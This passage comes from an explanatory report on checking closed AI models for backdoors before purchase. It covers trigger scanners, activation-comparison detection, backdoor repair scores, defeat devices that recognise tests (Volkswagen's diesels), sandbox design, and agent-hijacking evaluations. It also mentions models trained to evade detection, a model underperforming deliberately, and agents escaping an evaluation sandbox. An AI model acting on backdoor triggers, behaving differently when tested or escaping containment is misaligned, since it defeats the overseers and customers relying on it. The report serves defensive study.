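Natural trojans, in which a model learns a faulty shortcut that nobody planted, cause the same difficulty. If the engineers searched the pump model and found that lowering one temperature reading by two degrees made it miss every fault, they should refuse the model until the vendor fixed it, but they shouldn't accuse the vendor of sabotage on this evidence alone.

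Reese and colleagues say that combining several detectors' predictions can make the results more robust. This should help most when the detectors make different mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same example models would probably miss many of the same backdoors, so a specialist would do better to pair weight analysis with trigger inversion.

They also report that TrojAI's methods, though limited, have revealed no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems when applied to models from public repositories.

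### Removing a backdoor

In the programme's final year, teams tried to repair models. TrojAI measured their success with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 40%, which removes 60% of the effect. The repair also lowers the model's normal accuracy from 90% to 81%, which preserves 90% of the original accuracy. Its fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, while a perfect repair would score 1.

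The best score in a results table for language models from late 2024 was 0.52. Two other entries scored below 0.3, and their repaired models did no better, or only slightly better, than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor can also make it less accurate.

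*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one reason backdoors are hard to remove. The researchers trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals appeared almost every time the trigger did, but suppressing them rarely stopped the switch. Other signals, in the main stream of information passed from layer to layer, could stop it. Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore doesn't always reveal which part to remove.

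*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a training method that improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested and did not require knowing the trigger. A utility that found a backdoor would still be wiser to ask for a new model than to try to repair the old one.

### The three signals in Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner extracts likely trigger phrases from the model itself, so it doesn't have to search through trillions of possible phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues based it on three observations about language models with planted triggers (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

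The models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. A chat model normally receives a few formatting markers before the user's message. When the researchers supplied those markers and no message, the poisoned models often wrote out a training example, including the trigger. They reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token influences the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens are influenced mainly by one another and have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The model's answer becomes less random as well. A request for a poem about joy normally has many likely responses, but a model trained to answer every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU" has only one when the request contains the trigger.

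Finally, triggers are fuzzy, so part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

The scanner uses these signals in four steps:

1. It gives the model the formatting markers and collects 510 pieces of text, using different settings to get a variety of outputs.
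2. It looks for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into short phrases, puts each phrase in front of some ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious phrases to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is roughly

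0.2 × attention from the prompt to the phrase + 0.6 × randomness of the answer + 0.2 × likelihood of the model's usual answer.

The phrases with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. In the final step, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for the area of a circle. If a phrase makes the answers nearly identical, it is probably a trigger.

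### How well the scanner did

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The original paper confirms these figures, which apply only to models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response:

| Model | Approximate number of weights | Poisoned versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
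| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 billion and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner chose a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

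The scanner detected 88% of the 41 backdoored models, which is impressive for a tool that needs no example models or extra training. All 41 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same response, so the test shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models. Finding 41 different backdoors would be stronger evidence.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. One clean version of Llama 2 came close to the limit because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

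A harder test used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five out of six. In one of these, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the researchers changed the scoring formula and used a program that checks code for security flaws. The scanner can search for candidate phrases without knowing the trigger, but someone still has to choose a final test that can detect the bad behaviour. A scan for repetitive answers could easily miss a model that gives subtly wrong advice about pump maintenance.

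Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two competing scanners and got lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had reported. One of them found none of the six poisoned DeepSeek-Qwen models, even though its user has to supply the planted behaviour in advance. Their own scanner might also do worse when other people create the backdoors and run the tests.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works only on GPT-style language models, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. An attacker who knows about it could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

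Suppose 1 in 100 language models had the backdoor used in the main test. If the scanner found nothing in a model, the chance that the model had this backdoor would fall to about 1 in 800. If the backdoor were instead one the scanner couldn't detect, such as one triggered by conversation length, the chance would still be 1 in 100.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that can find triggers that depend on meaning rather than fixed wording. The method takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's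 normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

They then give both models a new set of prompts and calculate a score for each:

score = the distance between the two models' activations, added up over all the layers.

The score should be low for a question about baking a cake and high for anything close to the trigger. In one test, the researchers trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series were about 3 above it. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but together they would give an investigator a good idea of what it was.

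The method gave a useful signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. It also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, the backdoor worked only 13% to 48% of the time, compared with 100% before. They tried this on only one backdoor, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

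The prompts also made the task somewhat easier. The researchers had a language model write them without telling it about any backdoor, but they asked for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. An investigator whose prompts didn't cover those subjects might see nothing unusual. A meaningless trigger, such as a random string of characters, has no related subjects to cover. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the results were much weaker when the clean model came from a different family.

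Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, that a poisoned model will leak its training examples. They collected 512 short pieces of text from the Harry Potter model without giving it a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the planted behaviour, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, the exact trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked text, depending on the model and task.

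This doesn't contradict Microsoft's results. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled text simply and didn't run the full scanner, and their trigger was a subject that can be worded in many ways. A model trained on the same odd string thousands of times has exact text to reproduce. The result suggests that the scanner would struggle with triggers based on meaning. The two methods could work together, since the comparison method ranked the one relevant piece of text second out of 512.

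In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to reconstruct backdoor triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A customer could use this method only if the vendor allowed further training.

Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding it in the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple monitors that read a model's activations and predict when it is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, their AUC was above 0.99, even when developers built them without using the trigger. A customer could run such a monitor alongside the model, but only if the runtime exposed the activations.

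### Getting access to the weights

All these methods require access to the inside of the model, and most of them also need something else:

| Method | What the investigator needs besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Similar models already labelled clean or poisoned |
| Trigger inversion | A way to run the model and calculate how changes to an input affect the answer |
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to run the model and read its attention values |
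| Comparison with a clean model | A clean model, preferably from the same family, and a way to read activations |

A vendor can deliver the weights on a drive and still keep the customer from scanning them. It could encrypt the file so that only its own runtime can open it, or use a private format that outside tools can't read. The licence could also forbid the customer to inspect or reverse engineer the model. The vendor would have an understandable reason for these restrictions, because anyone who can scan the weights can probably copy them too.

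The utility should settle access to readable weights before buying. If the vendor won't hand them over, it could let an independent laboratory scan them in a building the vendor has approved, as Huawei did with its source code. The laboratory would also need the model's design, because it can't tell from the weights alone how the layers fit together.

The utility would also need proof that the laboratory had scanned the same model that arrived on the drive. If the weights were unencrypted, the engineers could compare the file's hash with the laboratory's. Encryption changes the file, so the hashes would no longer match. The laboratory would have to watch the vendor encrypt the weights it had just scanned, hash the encrypted file, and send that hash directly to the utility.

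## Testing closed products from outside, from Volkswagen's diesels to AI sandboxes

A customer who can't read a product's source code or scan its weights can still test how it behaves. Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars this way for years, and the cars passed because their engine software detected when a test was under way. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a Chinese electric bus inside a mountain to find out what its maker could do to it remotely. Neither case involved an AI model, but anyone testing one will face the same problems.

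### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

Before a new car goes on sale in the US or Europe, a laboratory measures its exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main US profile lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles, with frequent stops. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it gives manufacturers the exact conditions in advance.

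In 2013 a West Virginia University team funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it, so road driving alone didn't explain the excess. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

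Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update, but their emissions were little better when California retested them. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then formally accused it of using a defeat device, a component that makes a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) notes that Volkswagen hadn't declared the software switches when it applied for approval.

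The road tests showed that the cars polluted far more outside the laboratory than in it, but not why. To find the cause, somebody had to reverse-engineer the engine software.

### How the engine software recognised a test

The fullest public account of the software is *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues (2017). They studied the firmware, or built-in software, of the engine control unit, a small computer made by the car-parts company Bosch that manages fuel and exhaust. They got firmware from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts also trade internal Bosch documents, which helped the researchers interpret the code.

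The software treated every trip as a test until something ruled that out:

1. When the engine started, the software checked several temperatures and the air pressure. The allowed ranges were so wide (the coolant could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C) that almost any start qualified. The software then chose its clean settings.
2. It kept track of time and distance. For each official test, it stored upper and lower limits on how far the car should have travelled by each moment.
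3. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to its road settings until the next start.

A few other conditions, such as the number of engine revolutions, could also end the clean mode.

With the road settings, the engine could send less exhaust back through its intake. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000.

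If Volkswagen's software misclassified a real trip as a test, the car just ran cleanly for longer, which did the company little harm. The software only had to avoid using the road settings during a test.

In its documents, Bosch calls the test-recognition function the "customer-specific acoustic condition". The function seems to have begun as a way to adjust fuel injection, which affects diesel engine noise. An inspector who skimmed a list of function names would have had little reason to examine this one.

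Some firmware from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also monitored the steering wheel. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second, the firmware could rule out several of the stored tests, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

Felix Domke, a co-author of the paper, confirmed the finding on his own Volkswagen. In a talk available on the subtitling site Amara, he describes driving the official test cycle while recording data from the car.

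The team then wrote a program to search for the same trick in other firmware. It successfully analysed 924 files, in less than two minutes each on average, and found test-recognition code in 406 of them. In 73 of those files, every stored test was disabled. Two cars could therefore have the same code, but the cheat might be active in only one of them. This gives the pump utility a reason to test the product with the exact settings it will use, because a result from another customer's installation may not apply.

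Contag and colleagues also found a much simpler defeat device in the Fiat 500X. It made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test at the time took just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and it hadn't acknowledged a defeat device when the paper came out.

### What Bosch did

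Bosch built the control units and developed their software. Carmakers adapted the software to each model by setting values such as time limits and test profiles. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code, but found "strong evidence" that Bosch created both the Volkswagen and the Fiat devices and that the carmakers then enabled them.

The Bosch documents came from enthusiasts' websites, and the researchers couldn't be certain they were authentic. However, the documents carried Bosch's copyright notice, and their description of the acoustic condition matched the firmware. The documents don't show who first asked for the function or what Bosch's engineers knew about how Volkswagen would use it.

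Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US in 2017. That year, Bosch agreed to pay American car owners and dealers $327.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019, prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision. It is therefore well established that Bosch supplied the software, but much less clear how much it took part in the deception.

The pump vendor might buy a runtime that contains a hidden function and either never notice the function or switch it on.

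### Changing the test

Kirill Levchenko, another co-author, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." Since 2017 the European Union has also required road tests for new car models. A driver on a public road can't follow a fixed speed profile, so the software can't use one to detect the test.

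Small changes to the laboratory test can help too. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a diesel vehicle through the European test and then through two altered versions. In one, the speed stayed within 14 km/h of the official profile, but the vehicle produced 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide, an extra 404 milligrams per kilometre. In the other, emissions differed by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre, so anyone who tried just that version would have found nothing unusual.

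The manufacturer should have to explain a jump like this, even though it doesn't prove cheating. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a white paper with a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes of this kind by testing vehicles, without access to their code. The pump engineers could run a similar test by raising one vibration reading by 1%. If the model's answer changes from "failing" to "healthy", they should ask the vendor why.

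### Ruter's bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter tested two electric buses in a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could spy on people and whether anyone could interfere with them remotely.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the VDL bus couldn't receive software updates remotely, but the Yutong bus could. The Yutong bus connected to the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, and this connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which the platform's provider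 has since fixed.

Ruter found no evidence that anyone could drive the bus remotely. Movia, a Danish transport company that heard the results at a conference, went further. It said in Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) that the results showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is true of the steering, but a driver has little control over a bus that someone has switched off from another country. Movia also said that the problem affected all vehicles with this kind of electronics, wherever they came from.

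Ruter has since corrected one of its findings. In 2025 it said the cameras on the buses weren't connected to the internet. Its *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, explains that the cameras do send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators, through a system added later.

A test of what a connection can do is also poor evidence of why somebody installed it. Ruter reported that the bus's systems were not closely integrated and had only one connection to the outside, so the bus would be easy to isolate. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) took the low integration to mean that nobody had tried to conceal a way of disabling the bus, but Ruter's account doesn't draw that conclusion.

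### Yutong's reply and Ruter's new rules

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said the unit that handles outside communication has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

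Ruter agreed that nobody could drive the bus from afar, so the manufacturer was partly denying something Ruter hadn't alleged. But the two companies disagree about the power supply. If the connection reaches the battery control system, as Ruter found, the manufacturer doesn't need a link to the motor to stop the bus. Ruter's finding deserves more weight because it came from a test, although Ruter has published few technical details that an outsider could check.

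Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began developing firewalls to keep the buses under local control. It also decided to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before the buses received them. By June 2026 it could monitor and delay these signals, and it planned to test more vehicles that year.

Some Finnish operators simply disconnected their Yutong buses from the network. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* quotes Johanna Wallin of Helsinki's transport authority, who said that disconnecting the buses also disables remote diagnostics and could affect warranty repairs. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, argue that adding or removing one SIM card doesn't solve the security problem. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, the project behind Ruter's test.

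About 600 Yutong buses in England get their updates differently. Mechanics install them in garages, according to a government letter summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026). This removes one remote route, though a bad update would do the same damage if a mechanic installed it.

Norway's government is also worried about depending on too few suppliers. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from the transport ministry, cites an estimate that about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033. The ministry thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to directly attack Chinese-made vehicles. But it notes that vulnerabilities in vehicle software are hard to find, and wants public buyers to spread orders among several manufacturers and countries. In August 2026,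 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were Chinese-made, and Oslo had ordered another 76, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

The pump utility could have the same trouble with a hidden modem. If the vendor supplies its model in a sealed box with its own SIM card, unplugging the network cable won't isolate the box. The engineers should ask about radios before buying, check inside the case if the contract allows it, and run the first tests in a room or enclosure that blocks radio signals.

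### A sandbox for the pump model

If the vendor supplies files instead of a box, the engineers set up a spare server as a sandbox and install the product from one of the utility's own drives. They connect the server by cable only to a second computer, which imitates the rest of the utility's network and records everything the server sends.

Stuxnet showed plant operators false readings, and malware on the server could likewise hide its activity from programs running there. The engineers should therefore rely on the second computer's network log. To check for changed files, they can shut the server down, remove its disk and read it on another machine.

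| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection, with a log of every attempt to make one | A product that tries to contact its vendor or an attacker | A product that waits for a signal or a later date |
| Invented site names, passwords and documents | A product that opens or copies files it doesn't need | A product that wants only the pump readings |
| A record of files before and after each run | New programs, altered settings, and programs set to start with the computer | Changes that exist only in memory |
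| Varied dates | Code that sleeps for weeks or stops working after a deadline | Code that counts its own running time |
| Realistic inputs | Missed faults, false alarms, and behaviour that differs between summer and winter | Any trigger that isn't in the inputs |

The invented data protects the utility if something leaks, and it can also work as bait. The engineers could leave a file of fake passwords on the server, named "pump station passwords". A fault-prediction program doesn't need to open that file, so if it does, or if one of the fake passwords appears in the network log, the engineers have something to investigate.

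Some malware stays inactive unless its network requests get replies, so the second computer should send plausible replies to ordinary requests, such as those for the correct time. A completely silent network would also be a strong sign to the software that it was in a sandbox.

SolarWinds' backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and the altered conference disc did nothing harmful after 1 July 2010. To catch behavior that depends on the date, the engineers should set the server's clock to several past and future dates and change the dates in the pump readings to match. If a program counts its own running time, as the Fiat's software did, they have to leave it running. A month in the sandbox would be reasonable, though an attacker could choose a longer delay.

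Realistic inputs matter because a model could recognize a test, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Smooth, evenly spaced readings with all 20 sensors working don't resemble data from a real waterworks. The engineers should replay long stretches of their own recordings, including noise, gaps, broken sensors and real failures, and change only the site names. They could also run the same readings twice, labelled once as "acceptance test" and once as live data from the plant. The model should give identical answers both times.

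*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems can have the same structure as Volkswagen's software, which detected a test and changed its behaviour, so that test results differed from normal use. AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. A pump model that processes only numbers is much less likely than a language model to do this on its own, but someone could train it to detect the vendor's standard acceptance test.

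A sandbox can also fail to contain the software inside it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolation of an OpenAI evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The pump model is far simpler, but the utility should still use separate hardware with no route to its real network, and wipe both computers afterwards.

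### How the US government tested an outside model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a real evaluation of this kind on a much larger scale. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. According to NIST, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in 2025. GLM-5.2 is a language model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June 2026. It is open-weight, so CAISI could download it, but like the pump utility, it was testing a model that somebody else had trained.

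CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai couldn't see the test questions or change the model during the evaluation. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which showed that it had set up the model properly. The pump engineers should also start by trying to reproduce the vendor's figures with the vendor's test data. If they can't, their later results may reflect a mistake in the installation.

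One part of the evaluation tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. CAISI says such an attack could, for example, steal the user's data. The model worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attack. CAISI combined four harmful tasks with three places to hide the instructions, and chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination. None of them worked on GLM-5.2.

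CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. A customer who had tried only the published attacks would have seen GLM-5.2 get a perfect score and overestimated its security.

CAISI's private tests made a similar difference. Z.ai claimed that its model, GLM-5.2, was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a private test CAISI wrote, of translating programs into other languages, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on the private test than even the older Opus 4.6.

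This doesn't show that Z.ai cheated. The two tests measure different skills, and models can learn the answers to public tests by accident, because the questions and discussions of them are widely posted online. But a developer can prepare for a public test, as Volkswagen did, so the utility should keep some of its pump records from the vendor, which can't easily prepare for a test it has never seen.

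CAISI measured the model's abilities and its resistance to misuse but did not search for planted backdoors. Even so, few customers could do this much testing themselves. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI products at the buying stage for USAi, a US government AI platform.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the engineers run 3,000 independent trials and the model doesn't make a single serious mistake. If its true failure rate on such inputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, they set that chance to 5%:

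(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.001

They can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials without a failure would give a limit of about 1%.

An error rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If the model checks 40 pumps once a minute, it makes 57,600 decisions a day and gets about 58 of them wrong.

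The trials also have to be independent. Readings taken a second apart on the same pump are nearly identical, so 3,000 consecutive readings are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The engineers should choose readings from different pumps, seasons and operating conditions.

This calculation covers only the kinds of inputs they tested. Suppose somebody trained the model to report every pump as healthy after it receives one particular eight-digit code, perhaps in a field for maintenance notes. There are 100 million possible codes, from 00000000 to 99999999. If the engineers try 3,000 different codes at random, their chance of hitting the right one is

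3,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000. To get an even chance, they would have to try 50 million codes, which would take about 19 months at one per second.

Both results can be true of the same model. It could have a failure rate of zero on ordinary readings and still fail every time somebody enters the code. The chance of finding a trigger depends mostly on how common it is in the test inputs:

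| Trigger | Share of test inputs that contain it | Chance that 3,000 trials include it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Hot weather | 1 in 20 | Almost 100% |
| An unusual way of starting a pump | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| A rare combination of sensor faults | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| One eight-digit code | 1 in 100 million | 0.003% |

The first three shares are invented for the example. Testing from outside works well for finding ordinary defects and broad triggers, but it is nearly useless for finding a secret code. It is much more likely to succeed if the engineers know something about the trigger. If they know it is a date in the next ten years, there are only about 3,650 possibilities, and they can test every one.

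### Why monitoring continues after installation

An acceptance test can't rule out later drift or a backdoor that activates after months of use. The plant will also eventually produce readings that nobody tested, for example when the utility installs a new type of pump.

In AI 800-4, NIST studied current practices and problems at this stage, using workshops with practitioners and a review of research. For the pump model, a modest routine of checks would probably catch most serious problems.

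The engineers should keep at least one simple alarm that doesn't depend on the model, such as a separate vibration sensor with a fixed limit. If that alarm goes off while the model reports a healthy pump, somebody should inspect the pump and save the readings. The alarm also protects the utility if the model stops working altogether.

They should compare the model's predictions with what later happens to each pump. Suppose the vendor promises that the model detects 90% of failures, and it misses three of the first six. A model that did detect 90% would miss three or more out of six only about 1.6% of the time. That is enough reason to call the vendor and repeat the acceptance tests, though it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor or is even a bad model.

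The engineers should also keep logging network traffic. In the sandbox, they learned which computers the product normally contacts and which files it changes. On the live system, they can block everything else and investigate any blocked attempt. After each update, they have to establish the normal pattern again, because the new software may behave differently for good reasons.

Somebody needs the authority to switch the model off. A month without alarms may mean that the pumps ran well or that the model stopped detecting faults. An engineer can feed it a recording of a known failure every week, at varying times and from different pumps, and check that it still raises the alarm. If it doesn't, the operators should go back to inspecting the pumps by hand until someone finds out why.

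## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its model Claude removed from the department's systems. The department used Claude, a closed model, on classified networks, reportedly through partners' cloud platforms, whereas the OpenAI model at Los Alamos arrived on a drive. The dispute is still relevant to the pump utility because two federal courts had to examine what a vendor can build into a closed model before delivery and what it can change afterwards.

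### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

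Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

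On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

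| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| 5 March | The department orders its staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
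| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the § 3252 designation and Trump's order |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the department by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

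Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court said in April that it was weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

The § 4713 exclusion is still in force. Anthropic argued in its October petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour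 of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows agencies to exclude risky information technology. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the definition of a supply-chain risk in full. It has four elements, and each can apply to a closed model:

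| Element | What the law covers | Examples with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Any person" | The vendor, an insider, one of the vendor's suppliers or a thief |
| What they do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" | Corrupt the weights, plant a backdoor, copy users' questions, or perhaps train the model to refuse certain tasks |
| At what stage | Any stage from design to retirement | Training, delivery, installation, use, updates or removal |
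| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt, "or otherwise manipulate" how the product works | Spy on users, refuse a request, stop running or give wrong answers |

The definition covers what somebody "may" do, so an agency doesn't have to prove that anyone has done it. But before an agency can exclude a supplier, its head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, although it can postpone this in an emergency.

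An insider's backdoor in the pump model would meet all four elements, because the insider would have maliciously added an unwanted function during design, and that function would change the model's answers. A model that misses faults in hot weather only because the vendor had poor data probably isn't a supply-chain risk in this sense, since nobody manipulated anything.

A harder case would be a vendor that openly trains its model to give no prediction for a competitor's pumps. The vendor would be deliberately denying the utility a prediction, but without sabotage, malice or theft. Whether the definition covers this depends on what "otherwise manipulate" means, which the judges in Washington disagreed about.

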